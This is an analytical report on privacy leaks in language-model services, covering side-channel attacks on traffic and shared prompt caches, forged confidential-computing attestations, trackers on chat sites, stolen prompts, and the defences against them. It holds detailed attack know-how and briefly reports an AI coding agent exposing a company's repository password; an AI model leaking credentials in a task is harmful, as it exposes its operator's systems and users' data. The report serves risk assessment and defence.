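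Max pooling finds the largest number in each small window of a picture's data. PyTorch's code went through the numbers in order and updated its record whenever it met a larger one, so the sequence 1, 5, 9 required three updates and 9, 5, 1 required one. Pictures of different things tend to produce different patterns, so their total running times differ. Shukla and colleagues tested ten kinds of picture on an Intel server and could tell apart 43 of the 45 possible pairs by typical running time.

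Shukla and colleagues then trained a classifier that identified the kind of picture correctly 99.35% of the time on 2,000 new samples. Each sample combined 100 pictures of the same kind, each timed 500 times, so one sample took 50,000 runs. The timings also came from a clock inside the model's own code. The adversary they describe is another client who can observe the victim's connection, and such a client cannot read that clock and gets only one timing per upload. The study is therefore convincing evidence that the code has a flaw, but only weak evidence that it threatens users.

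Two extra lines of code removed the flaw by making the operation take the same time for every picture, with no loss of accuracy. Meta, which developed PyTorch, acknowledged the report. Differential privacy does not replace this fix because it does not control running time. Between 69% and 96% of the pairs remained distinguishable in models trained with it.

*THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a model's weights, not on its users. It exploits AMX, a unit in recent Intel server processors that multiplies large tables of numbers and works faster when the numbers include zeros. A thousand multiplications took 54,005 processor cycles on average with no zeros and 38,747 with all zeros. By sending chosen inputs from another program on the same server, the researchers found out in 50 minutes which of 64 weights in a one-layer network were zero.

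Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so THOR exposes part of the owner's model, not anything a user typed. At 64 weights every 50 minutes, THOR would take about a year and a half to go through a network with a million weights, and the attacker would still not know the values of the nonzero weights. FeatureBleed, a later study by several of the same researchers, used a similar effect to guess at private records.

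### An adversary who controls the host

The operator of a server can normally read everything in its memory, and so can an intruder who gains full control of it. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this by having the processor encrypt the memory of a protected program or virtual machine with keys that the host's other software cannot obtain. Intel and AMD build the feature into server processors, and Nvidia offers a version for GPUs.

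A remote customer needs to know that the protection is on before sending any data. The chip therefore produces an attestation, a signed statement that includes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The customer's device checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer and that the fingerprint matches the software it expects. If both checks pass, the device can encrypt the prompt so that only that software can read it.

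A valid attestation proves that a genuine chip started a particular piece of software. It does not prove that the software is harmless, since a program that logs every prompt can be attested too, so somebody has to inspect the code. Attestation also does not show who has physical access to the machine or hide running times. Dizani and colleagues warn that the timing differences they found persist inside Intel's protected areas.

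Physical access was the larger gap. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used second-hand parts costing less than $1,000 to build a device that records data passing between a server's processor and its memory. The data is encrypted, but writing the same value to the same memory address always produces the same encrypted bytes. By recognising repeated values, they recovered the key used to authenticate an Intel processor's attestations.

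Anyone who holds that key can sign a false attestation for any software on any machine. Chuang and colleagues used a false attestation to pass Nvidia's confidential-computing check while running a language-model application with no protection. They took the GPU's part of the proof from a different computer. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack takes about 15 minutes, and Intel's checks gave the highest trust rating to a forged statement with nonsensical contents.

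TEE.fail, which became public in October 2025, works on the DDR5 memory in current servers. Two other attacks from that year, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory, SecurityWeek reported. Intel and AMD both consider attacks that need physical access to be outside the scope of their products' protections. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update, the usual way of correcting a processor after sale, cannot change how current chips encrypt memory.

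How much this matters depends on who has physical access to the server. In a guarded data centre, an attacker needs a corrupt technician or a cooperative operator. On networks that let anyone contribute a server, common among blockchain projects, the server's owner is the person the protection is meant to keep out. Some of these networks have started to accept attestations only from machines known to be in secure locations. Customers then have to trust whoever vouches for the location, but they are still protected from an intruder who has only remote access.

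Some designs also try to limit the damage that one compromised machine can do. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone, and promises that an attacker cannot single out one user without a broad attack on the whole system. An outside company relays the requests, which hides the user's internet address, and the credentials sent with each request do not identify the user. The phone encrypts the request only for machines whose software fingerprints appear in a public log. Meta makes a similar promise for WhatsApp's Private Processing, which also uses anonymous credentials and an outside relay.

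Suppose an attacker controls one machine in 1,000 and has a forged attestation for it. If the operator can steer traffic, it can send every request from a chosen journalist to that machine. If requests go to random machines without the sender's identity, each has a 0.1% chance of reaching that machine. A journalist who sends 1,000 requests then has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>) of having at least one read by the attacker. But the attacker cannot choose which one, and will not know whose it is unless the text identifies the journalist.

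## From laboratory accuracy to real risk

Researchers obtained almost all the accuracy figures for these attacks with their own accounts, traffic or servers. An operator deciding what to fix needs a different number: how many customers' conversations a real adversary would expose, and how often the adversary would be wrong. An assessor can turn a published result into such an estimate in three steps:

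1. List what the study assumed about the adversary, the users and the service.
2. Replace each assumption with the condition at the real service. If nobody has measured the effect, try an optimistic and a pessimistic value.
3. Recompute the result as the number of right and wrong conclusions over some period, such as a month.

The third step often changes the picture most, because it brings in the base rate, which is how often the thing the adversary looks for occurs in the traffic it watches. Laboratory tests usually make the target common, since rare targets would require enormous collections of traffic. The adversary cares most about precision, the share of its alarms that are right:

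precision = (b · r) / (b · r + (1 − b) · f)

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the conversations about some topic, and a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If the base rate is 50%, so that half of all conversations concern the topic, about 99% of its alarms are correct. If the base rate is one in 10,000, it raises about 110 false alarms for every true one.

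### What "100% precision" means for a rare topic

Whisper Leak, the attack that recognises conversations about money laundering from packet sizes and timing, appears to avoid this problem. McDonald and Bar Or report that for 17 of the 28 models, the classifier could find 20% of these conversations with 100% precision, even when there were 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering.

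The 100% is a projection from a much smaller test. McDonald and Bar Or measured how often the classifier flagged background questions in the test set and scaled that rate up to 10,000 background conversations for each target. If the classifier flagged none in the test, the projected number of false alarms is zero at any ratio.

The size of the test set therefore matters a great deal. The paper does not give the number of background questions in it, but the results point to about 2,343, a fifth of the 11,716 that the researchers collected. For four of the models, precision drops from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. A single false alarm among 2,343 questions, scaled up to 10,000, becomes 4.27 false alarms, and

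0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) ≈ 10.5%

One misclassified Quora question was thus enough to reduce the projected precision from 100% to 10.5%.

If a test has a false-alarm rate of f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent tries is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper limit on the rate when a test produces no false alarms. For 2,343 questions the limit is 0.128%, or 12.8 false alarms per 10,000 conversations. If one of those 10,000 conversations is a target, an adversary with 20% recall would get an average of 0.2 true alarms, so its precision could be as low as 1.5%.

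McDonald and Bar Or repeated the test with five random splits of the data, but all five drew on the same 11,716 questions. Even if all of those questions had been in the test set and none had raised an alarm, the upper limit on the false-positive rate would be 0.026%, and precision could still be as low as 7%. The table shows how these lower limits on precision change with the base rate at 20% recall.

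| Conversations on the topic | Lowest precision, 2,343 questions without a false alarm | Lowest precision, 11,716 questions without a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% | 44% |
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 89% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 99% |

The true precision may be far above these limits. For eight models, the classifier raised no false alarms at 50% recall, which suggests that it separated the two groups by a comfortable margin. But the test was too small to confirm this for a rare topic. A test would need about 150,000 background conversations with no false alarms to show that at least half the alarms would be right when one conversation in 10,000 is on the topic and recall is 20%. The largest collection in the study had roughly 109,000, all from GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers. The projected precision for that setup at 20% recall was only 0.4%.

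Suppose an internet provider's customers hold a million conversations a month with one of the 17 models, and 100 of these concern money laundering. At 20% recall, the provider would correctly flag 20 of them. It would also flag between 0 and 1,280 conversations on other topics, and it can't narrow that range using the published test.

The recall figure is also uncertain because each test used only 20 phrasings of the target question, recorded up to 100 times each. Repeated recordings of the same phrasing are not independent samples of how people ask about money laundering. A classifier that always recognised four of the phrasings and never recognised the other 16 would also have a recall of 20%.

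### Watching the same person repeatedly

An internet provider sees a customer's traffic for months, so it doesn't have to rely on one alarm. Suppose one user in 10,000 holds ten conversations about the topic, while every other user holds ten about other things. The observer flags anyone who sets off at least two alarms. With 20% recall, it catches 62% of the target users. With a false-alarm rate of 0.128%, it wrongly flags about 0.73 users in every 10,000. Its precision is then

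0.62 / (0.62 + 0.73) ≈ 46%

The same classifier has a precision of 1.5% when it classifies one conversation per person. McDonald and Bar Or expected repeated observation to help the adversary but did not test it, and this calculation suggests they were right.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which favors the adversary. A bank's compliance officer may ask many questions that resemble the target, so the classifier would repeatedly make the same mistake about that person. A user with an unusual way of writing might never set off an alarm.

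### What a closed world leaves out

A closed-world test can show that two kinds of traffic differ, but not how the classifier treats traffic of a kind it never trained on. Whisper Leak uses a harder test because its background questions cover many subjects, but few of them are likely to resemble the target closely.

Users of a real service ask many questions that are close to the target topic but outside it. Someone who asks whether tax evasion or insider trading is illegal may receive an answer that starts much like the answers about money laundering. Suppose that one background conversation in 100 is a near miss like this, and that the classifier wrongly flags 5% of these and no other background conversations. That produces five false alarms per 10,000 conversations, so precision at 20% recall would be under 4%. To measure a realistic false-alarm rate, a tester should therefore include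 near misses in the background data as often as users ask them.

Privacy researchers have already debated the gap between laboratory accuracy and real risk in work on website fingerprinting, where an observer tries to work out from encrypted traffic which site somebody is visiting through the Tor anonymity network. Early studies reported very high accuracy. In *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014) repeated such attacks under conditions the earlier studies had left out. Differences in browsing habits, location and Tor browser version all reduced accuracy considerably. They also found that earlier studies that let users visit sites outside the monitored list had neglected the base rate.

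Later attacks did better, and Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022) tested one of them on genuine Tor traffic in *Online Website Fingerprinting*. Accuracy was above 95% when the adversary monitored five popular sites, but below 80% when it monitored 25. They concluded that an adversary could probably monitor only a small set of sites in practice.

Both sides of that argument turned out to be partly right, and the same is likely for language models. An observer looking for one subject is in a similar position to one who monitors five websites, but an observer who wants to sort everybody's conversations into hundreds of subjects should expect to do much worse. The comparison is imperfect. A web page looks roughly the same to each visitor, but an assistant's answers are harder to recognise because it writes a new one every time. But a few assistants account for a large share of use, so an observer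 has fewer services to learn.

None of the six teams that recorded assistants' streaming traffic tested an attack on genuine users, whereas the 2022 Tor study did. A provider could run such a test on its own service, with its users' consent and without storing their text.

### The same sum for a shared cache

Base rates matter just as much when the adversary is a fellow tenant checking whether someone recently sent a certain text. On a single test server at up to half load, Sun and Xiao measured an advantage (recall minus the false-alarm rate) of at least 0.98 from one attempt. Several combinations of recall and false-alarm rate can produce an advantage of 0.98. When few of the texts the adversary checks are in the cache, these combinations differ greatly in the share of detections that are correct.

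| False-alarm rate | Recall | Precision, 1 text in 2 cached | Precision, 1 in 100 cached | Precision, 1 in 1,000 cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6% | 98.6% | 99% | 62% | 14% |
| 2% | 100% | 98% | 34% | 5% |

The "1 in 2" column applies to a competitor who has good reason to think that a law firm's assistant is reading a particular agreement, and who can therefore trust the answer. The last column applies to someone who tests 1,000 leaked documents to see which are in use, where most positive answers may be wrong. An operator assessing such a result should ask for the two rates separately.

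The other assumptions of this attack concern traffic. The adversary detects the saving by sending a burst of its own requests around its guess, and other customers' requests can spoil the reading if they arrive during the burst. If those requests arrive at random at an average of λ per second, and the burst occupies w seconds, then

chance that nobody interrupts = e<sup>−λw</sup>

For a text of 1,024 tokens on an Nvidia L40S GPU, Sun and Xiao describe a burst of 51 requests sent within about 76 milliseconds. The server needs about 22 milliseconds more to take them in, so the period w in which other requests can disturb the burst lasts roughly 0.098 seconds. At half of this server's capacity, 2.27 other requests arrive each second, and the burst has an 80% chance of running undisturbed. That chance would fall to 37% at ten requests a second and 14% at 20. Sending the burst faster improves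 the chance only up to a point, because the server would still need 22 milliseconds to take in an instantaneous burst.

An interruption does not always ruin the reading, so the attack can work better than the formula guarantees, as it did in the tests at half load. When several servers share one entry point, the formula has to include every request that arrives there, and a large provider receives far more than ten a second. For texts of 4,096 tokens or more, the attack still had an advantage of at least 0.66 when a router spread requests over two or four servers and sent matching prompts to the same one. Sun and Xiao did not test it at the scale of a major provider.

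Even if a provider enforces its per-minute rate limit second by second, an adversary can send a burst of 51 requests by using an account allowed about 3,000 requests a minute or by splitting the burst across a few accounts. Automatic detection is also difficult because some honest customers send batches of long documents and ask for a one-word classification of each, and Sun and Xiao point out that an adversary can make its burst look like such a batch. A rule that blocked this traffic pattern would also block those customers.

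### How serious are these attacks?

Researchers and providers disagree about whether operators should treat these attacks as urgent.

The bottom row of the first table supports the view that the attacks are practical. When a security service already suspects a certain accountant, far more than one in 10,000 of the conversations it watches are relevant. If one in ten of the accountant's conversations concerns the topic, at least 95% of alarms are correct, even on the most cautious reading of the test. The service can also wait, since passive recording takes few resources and the target cannot notice it.

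False alarms may not deter the adversary much, because a state can use the classifier as a first filter and examine the flagged people by other means. At a precision of 1.5%, it would investigate about 65 people who had not asked about the topic for each one who had, and the classifier's low precision would not protect them. McDonald and Bar Or also describe their results as a lower bound on what an adversary could do, because they did not test multi-turn conversations and their classifiers improved with more training data.

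Four providers changed their products in response to Whisper Leak. One of them, Microsoft, rated the risk as moderate. McDonald and Bar Or, who wrote the paper, work for Microsoft, so its response is less independent than the other three.

There are also good arguments for rating the risk of these attacks as low. The adversary needs a place on the network path, a separate classifier for each model, and fresh examples whenever the provider changes something. Carlini and Nasr found this when their attack on GPT-3.5 stopped working within a month. Some providers declined to fix Whisper Leak, though the paper does not explain their reasons in detail. The timing leak in vLLM's prompt cache has a severity score of 2.6 out of 10. After testing Microsoft's padding, McDonald and Bar Or thought that Whisper Leak was probably no longer a practical risk with current methods.

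Sceptics can also cite *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 271 industry practitioners about how they used AI and compared their answers with the threat models of the six most studied attacks. All six applied to some real systems, but researchers often assumed that the attacker had information it would seldom have in practice. Traffic analysis was not among the six, but the criticism also fits several of the studies here, such as those in which the adversary knows exactly where each conversation starts and ends.

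Whether a company fixes the leak or declines to doesn't establish how serious the risk is. Padding requires few resources, so a company may add it to address a small risk or avoid bad publicity, and a company that declines may have other priorities. The vLLM score is low partly because the leaked information counts as limited under CVSS, regardless of what the text was about.

The disagreement largely disappears once the threat model specifies the adversary and the base rate. Whisper Leak is unproven as a way to screen a whole population for a rare subject, and the published data are consistent with it being nearly useless for that purpose. It is a serious threat, however, when an adversary monitors a short list of people using an unpadded service. Operators whose users include journalists, dissidents or lawyers should plan for this targeted monitoring, because those are the users somebody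 has a reason to watch.

### Trackers on the chat page

An adversary with a choice will normally take the easiest route to the data, and some routes give access to the text itself. For example, many chat websites load scripts from advertising and analytics companies, and these scripts run in the user's browser, where the conversation is readable.

*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 chatbots between 6 and 20 May 2026. The researchers opened accounts, asked an everyday question and a sensitive one, switched between the two conversations, and recorded everything the browser sent to other companies. Of the 42 sites, 21 sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent prompts word for word.

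| Kind of chatbot | Sites tested | Sent conversation titles to trackers | Sent full prompts to trackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 25 | 13 | 4 |
| Education, health and legal | 17 | 8 | 5 |

The titles leaked because tracking scripts routinely read page titles, and a chat site usually writes a short summary of each conversation to use as the page title. Reading titles is harmless on other sites, such as news sites, where they are only headlines. On a chat site, the script collects a summary of what the user asked. A title is much better evidence of a conversation's topic than a classifier's guess from packet sizes.

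The company running the tracker often learns who the user is as well. Of the 13 general-purpose sites that leaked titles, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, sometimes in a scrambled form that still works as an identifier. On eight sites, the same company received both the title and the email address, and on six of those, Bekos and colleagues found a link between the two, such as a shared cookie. The legal assistant AI Lawyer sent both to Meta and ByteDance in the same request.

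These figures describe popular sites with free accounts, under default settings and with cookies accepted. The team usually ran one session per configuration and did not test mobile apps. Half of this sample leaked titles, but that doesn't mean half of all chatbots do. ChatGPT and Grok, both among the 21, had removed the trackers before the team's second experiment.

### Secrets planted in prompts

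The clearest evidence that strangers have obtained and used other people's prompts comes from an experiment by the security company Dragos, described in Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). Dragos sent AI providers about two million test prompts containing traceable secrets. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), each prompt contained a unique web address and fake credentials for Amazon's cloud, AWS. The credentials belonged to empty accounts, so nobody had a legitimate reason to use them. Moore's team put each secret into only one request to one provider, so it could trace any later use to that request.

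Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes signs of compromise at three or more providers during the experiment, which ran from July to November 2026. In the largest case, thieves took a couple of hundred AWS keys, tried some within hours, and later made tens of thousands of requests with them. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica, adds that the thieves looked for stored files and passwords and tried to create their own users to keep their access. Some stolen prompts came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which Moore took as a sign that the thieves were copying data where requests entered the provider's systems.

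Other prompts reached third parties without a break-in. Some resellers on a marketplace for AI services could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Between July and October, a Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the planted web addresses from more than half the requests sent to its models. They also opened those from about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", settings under which a provider should not keep the text. A visit proves that some system processed the text for another purpose, but not that a person read it, since an automated program may have opened the address.

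OpenRouter, the gateway whose customers could share cached prompts, reacted within days. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (a provider's entry points for particular models), some of them only as a precaution. OpenRouter found no sign of a breach of its own systems.

Three providers published notices, and ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises what went wrong at each:

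- **Together AI.** An AI coding agent exposed a password for the company's code repository, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
- **Phala.** An attacker took over a server that was processing requests from OpenRouter on 21 and 22 October, and may have kept access until 8 November.
- **Novita.** A routing mistake sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself between 28 May and 11 November.

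ENTER.CO also says these were the three providers OpenRouter dropped. OpenRouter's announcement lists them only as providers that had published notices, and by 1 December OpenRouter had not named the ones it removed.

Planted secrets reveal only leaks that somebody acts on. A thief who copies prompts and never tries the keys goes unnoticed, so the number of keys used is a lower bound on the number stolen. The method also can't show whether anyone uses side channels, because an attack on packet sizes recovers a topic or a plausible sentence, while an AWS key works only if every character is right. A random string is close to the worst target for such an attack. An internet provider could have classified all two million conversations without using any of the planted keys.

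### Which route is open to which adversary

The easier routes lead to different people, so a comparison has to take one adversary at a time.

| Route | Who obtains the data | What they obtain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet sizes and times | Someone on the user's network path | A probable topic, sometimes approximate text | Researchers' own traffic to commercial services |
| Shared prompt cache | Another customer of the service or gateway | Whether someone recently sent a text the customer already has | Researchers' own accounts and servers |
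| Trackers on the website | Advertising and analytics companies | The title, sometimes the full prompt, often an email address | Test accounts on 42 live chatbots |
| Copied prompts | Thieves, resellers or other AI companies | The full text | Strangers' use of planted secrets |

A guest on the café's Wi-Fi gains nothing directly from the trackers, because the browser also encrypts what it sends to them. A government that can compel an advertising company to hand over records may get titles and email addresses without a classifier and with hardly any false alarms. A foreign government without that power may have only the packets to work with.

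If a chatbot passes titles to advertisers, padding would therefore give its ordinary users little extra privacy until the operator removes the trackers. An operator can do that in an afternoon and check the result by watching what a browser sends. Stolen prompts are harder to prevent because a customer cannot inspect a provider's servers. Moore advises organisations to run models on their own equipment where they can, and otherwise to deal directly with a major provider rather than through a gateway's usual pool of hosts. Dealing directly also avoids the cache that a gateway's customers share. A path observer can still see the connection, which then goes straight to the model company.

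## Choosing a defence and testing it

A defence usually works against only one adversary position. For example, padding obscures packet sizes but doesn't prevent leaks through a shared prompt cache, and separating the caches leaves packet sizes visible. An operator therefore has to choose a defence for each adversary in the threat model and check from that adversary's position that the signal is gone.

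### Against a path observer

| Defence | What the server does | What an observer still sees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds filler of random length to every message | Times, number of messages, rough total size | A little bandwidth |
| Batching | Sends several tokens together | Sizes and times of the batches | Text appears in jumps |
| Injected packets | Sends dummy messages at random moments | Real and dummy messages mixed together | Two to three times the traffic |
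| Constant-rate sending | Sends a message of fixed size at fixed intervals, using filler when no text is ready | When the exchange starts and ends | Bandwidth, and delay if the model writes faster than the server sends |
| No streaming | Sends the finished answer in one piece | Total size and total time | The user waits for the whole answer |

McDonald and Bar Or tested padding, batching and injection against Whisper Leak, their classifier for conversations about money laundering. The scores below are for GPT-4o mini.

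| Defence | Host | How they tested it | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft | New recordings with the host's padding on and off | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | OpenAI | Existing recordings, with packets merged afterwards | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injected packets | OpenAI | Existing recordings, with dummy packets added afterwards | 98.1% | 93.3% |

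The comparison used GPT-4o mini because the attack worked well on it and the defences worked badly. For most other models tested, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk. The benefit of injection also varied by model. It lowered the score of a classifier that used only packet sizes from 90.0% to 72.1% on xAI's Grok 3 mini, but did not lower it on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which already put about 55 tokens into each message.

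Even a drop of four or five points in a classifier's score can matter a great deal to an observer who screens a whole population. In the main Whisper Leak test, the classifier scored 98.6% on GPT-4o mini traffic from OpenAI's servers and raised no false alarms at 20% recall. On traffic from the same model on Microsoft's servers, it scored 93.4%, and its projected precision at the same recall was only 1.5% when one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic. That corresponds to about 13 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, which would matter little to an observer who watches only people already under suspicion. McDonald and Bar Or did not publish false-alarm rates for defended traffic, so this comparison is only a rough guide to what padding achieves.

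The undefended scores also vary between recordings. Without padding, the score for Microsoft's GPT-4o mini was 93.4% in the main test and 97.5% in the padding test. That difference is almost as large as the effect of the padding, so a tester should compare only recordings made side by side. The padding result comes from only one type of classifier.

Constant-rate sending protects much better because message sizes and gaps no longer depend on the text. A server that sends 100 bytes every 20 milliseconds uses 5,000 bytes a second, which is trivial for one answer but adds up to 432 megabytes per user if the connection runs all day. If the server stops when the answer ends, the observer learns how long the answer was. The server can hide most of this by, for example, sending filler until the next multiple of ten seconds.

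NetShaper, the differentially private system by Sabzi and colleagues, uses less filler because its sending rate follows the real traffic. It runs on a separate machine in front of several applications, so an operator can add it without rewriting the chat software.

Turning off streaming hides the sizes of individual pieces but leaves the total size visible. An operator can round each answer up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 kilobytes, so that its size reveals at most two bits. The response time still reveals roughly how many tokens the model wrote, unless the server also holds every reply until a fixed time after the request. At 50 tokens a second, a user would wait six seconds for the first word of a 300-token answer. That wait is acceptable for a form or an overnight translation, but annoying in a chat.

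Sending tokens in batches and padding every batch to the same size is a sensible choice for most chat services. Batching hides much of the timing between tokens, and padding hides their lengths. At 50 tokens a second, a batch of five delays its first token by only 80 milliseconds. McDonald and Bar Or did not test this combination, so an operator has to measure how well it works. The padding must also cover the last link to the user.

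### Against a fellow tenant: separate caches

The simplest way to stop customers from detecting one another's prompts is to give each account its own prompt cache. This does not protect people who share an account, such as the users of a gateway, from one another. Each cache should instead serve one trust domain, which is a group of users who can learn things about one another without harm.

A cache salt can draw that boundary. vLLM stores text in blocks and computes each block's key from the block's tokens and the previous block's key. A salt is an extra value that goes into the first key and so changes every later key. Two requests with different salts therefore cannot share blocks, even if their text is identical.

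Sun and Xiao recommend one salt per trust domain, supplied by whichever system can distinguish the domains. A model provider can distinguish only accounts, but a gateway can distinguish its customers and a hospital's software can distinguish its patients. Fahey similarly suggests that gateways forward an identifier for each user, and that providers keep a separate cache for each one. OpenAI's cache key is not a substitute because it only influences which server handles a request, so two users with different keys can still reach the same server and share its cache.

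Operators who cannot set a salt can get nearly the same effect by putting a value unique to each customer near the start of the prompt. Addagada notes that this prevents almost all matches between customers. The value should be long and random, because an adversary who guessed it could put it into their own prompts.

The delay that separate caches add depends on how much text customers have in common and how busy the server is. Yan and Zhang measured the time to first token when 64 customers shared one long opening. At 8 requests a second, separate caches made almost no difference (88 ms instead of 86 ms). At 16 a second, close to the server's capacity, they raised the time from 542 ms to 1,858 ms because the GPU kept processing the same opening for different customers. Pennas and colleagues also tested a workload in which users repeated their own prompts but shared none with others, and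 separate caches performed about as well as a shared one.

### Three attempts to keep some sharing

Researchers have proposed several ways to recover some of this lost speed, including three systems published in 2026.

Addagada describes KVGov as a governance layer for the cache. It computes each customer's salt from the customer's identity and a secret on the server, which takes about 1.3 microseconds longer than computing an unsalted key. In a simulation, three published attacks always succeeded without protection and never succeeded with the salt. Addagada notes that both results follow from the simulation's design, since a guess with a different salt cannot match. Clearing the cache between sessions instead of salting let one attack succeed 19.5% of the time.

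Two of KVGov's ideas are meant to avoid full separation. One adds random delays with a standard deviation of 20 ms. In the simulation, this stopped an attack that compares response times but had no effect on one that checks directly whether a text is in the cache. The other applies the salt only from the point where customers' prompts diverge. For a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, the server would process 8 blocks instead of 133, and Addagada estimates that it would keep 93% of the time saved by caching. The estimate is calculated from other measurements, and current serving software has no setting for this method.

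**CacheSolidarity**, by Pennas and colleagues, records which user created each cache entry. The first time another user reuses an entry, the server allows it and flags the entry. After that, other users can reuse the text up to the flag but not what the owner wrote beyond it. The bookkeeping takes 0.007 ms per request, and the system achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than separate caches.

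Pennas and colleagues estimate that CacheSolidarity protects 96% of prompts with private details. It does not stop a guess that is right the first time, or one that matches the very first cache entry. Pennas and colleagues recommend full separation for anyone who needs absolute security. The system can switch itself off when cached and uncached prompts take about the same time, as they often do on a busy server.

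Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, keeps the cache shared and counts how many different continuations a user tries after the same sensitive opening, because someone guessing a secret needs to try many. By default, the first continuation passes at full speed. A second one soon afterwards triggers a lockdown, in which the server holds back the whole reply until about 97% of uncached replies would have started. The GPU continues with other work during the delay. In one test, an ordinary first visit took 150 ms and a request during an attack took 418 ms.

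Only Yan and Zhang have tested Mirage, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It cut the success rates of three attacks from as high as 92% to at most 0.4%. The guarantee covers the timing of replies during a lockdown, and only if the server has classified the opening as sensitive. It also depends on how closely the delayed replies resemble uncached ones, which Yan and Zhang estimated by training classifiers to tell the two apart.

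The reported estimate of the remaining advantage for the smallest model is 0.06, based on a classifier score of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. On the 14-billion-parameter model, one classifier reached 0.63, which the same conversion turns into an advantage of 0.26. Some of that may be measurement noise, but an advantage of 0.26 would be a substantial leak. The default setting also does little against an adversary who already has a document and wants to know whether somebody sent it, because that takes only one guess.

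### Why a visible saving is also a signal

Sun and Xiao proved a limit on what any such system can achieve. Suppose no customer can tell whether other customers have sent a certain text. Everything a customer receives, including the reply times, must then follow the same distribution in both cases. The average reply time must therefore be the same too, so the customer has gained nothing from the others' text. If the service tolerates a small advantage ε, then

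average gain ≤ R · k · ε

where k is the number of other accounts that sent the text and R is the range of possible reply times. With a timeout of 10 seconds, one other account and an ε of 0.001, the average gain is at most 10 ms. A cache hit on 1,024 tokens saved about 68 ms on Sun and Xiao's GPU, so customers would have to give up most of that speed.

The proof applies to customers within ordinary rate limits and to victims whose behaviour is as regular as Sun and Xiao's definition requires. It is still unknown whether a provider could safely give the savings to very large customers while hiding them from everyone else.

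A provider can hold every reply until the moment it would have been ready without sharing. The GPU still does less work, but customers see no benefit. Because the provider cannot predict the release time exactly, it has to add small safety pauses. Sun and Xiao estimate that on a constantly busy server, these pauses would use up the saving from one 1,024-token cache hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

They also attacked several defences by timing requests queued behind the guess. The table gives the adversary's advantage, where 1 is perfect.

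| What they tested | Advantage |
|---|---|
| A perfect disguise for the reply to the guess, on vLLM and SGLang | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| KVGov's 20 ms random delays, for texts of 1,024 tokens or more, idle server | about 0.99 |
| The same delays on a server at up to half load | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| CacheSolidarity, first reuse by another account | 0.98 |
| CacheSolidarity, reading its flags | 0.97 to 0.98 |

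KVGov's delays failed because an adversary can average them out over several of its own requests. If it places k requests before the guess and k after it, and the hit moves the later ones forward by s, the standard deviation σ needed to keep the advantage below 0.1 is roughly

σ ≈ √(k/2) · s / 0.25

With eight requests on each side and a shift of 69 ms, σ has to be about 0.55 seconds, 27 times KVGov's setting. Sun and Xiao did not attack KVGov's salt, since by their definition a separate salt for each account leaks nothing. They argue that if KVGov salts only the part after a shared template, an adversary can still learn whether someone used the template. This leak may be harmless if the template is public, but not if it is confidential.

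CacheSolidarity's flags created a new leak, because a flag left by the victim's request determines how much of a later guess the server can reuse. The public code lacked the component that switches protection off, so Sun and Xiao kept protection on throughout. They also fixed a bug that left old flags behind. Their result of 0.98 is compatible with the 96% protection that Pennas and colleagues report, because the 96% figure excludes correct first guesses, and Sun and Xiao's adversary already has the text and so guesses correctly the first time.

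The missing component could make matters worse because it measures the danger only by the gap between response times for cached and uncached prompts. With a 1,024-token text at half load, Sun and Xiao's adversary learned little from those times but still succeeded by timing the requests queued behind the guess. The component might therefore turn protection off while this attack still works, although nobody has tested that.

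Nobody has tried the queue attack on Mirage either, but Mirage leaves the GPU's schedule unchanged, so the attack should work there too.

Services whose customers don't know each other should use one salt per trust domain. Sharing is reasonable for text whose use isn't secret, such as the standard instructions of a public chatbot.

### How to test a defence

Testing a defence means running the privacy game on the real service with the defence switched on. The test should use the operator's own accounts and invented secrets.

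1. Build two worlds that differ only in the secret, and choose one at random for each trial. Sun and Xiao used fresh random text every time, so that earlier trials could not fill the cache. Fahey alternated cached and uncached requests, so that a slow period on the network affected both.
2. Measure from the adversary's real position. For a fellow tenant, that means a rented computer and an ordinary account. For a path observer, it means the user's side of the last server that handles the text.
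3. Let the attacker adapt. A classifier trained on unpadded traffic will probably fail on padded traffic, but a real adversary would retrain it. Sun and Xiao's first way of reading the replies dropped to between 0.41 and 0.95 under KVGov's delays on a loaded server. When they grouped the replies by the regular rhythm of the server's steps instead, the advantage returned to at least 0.987.
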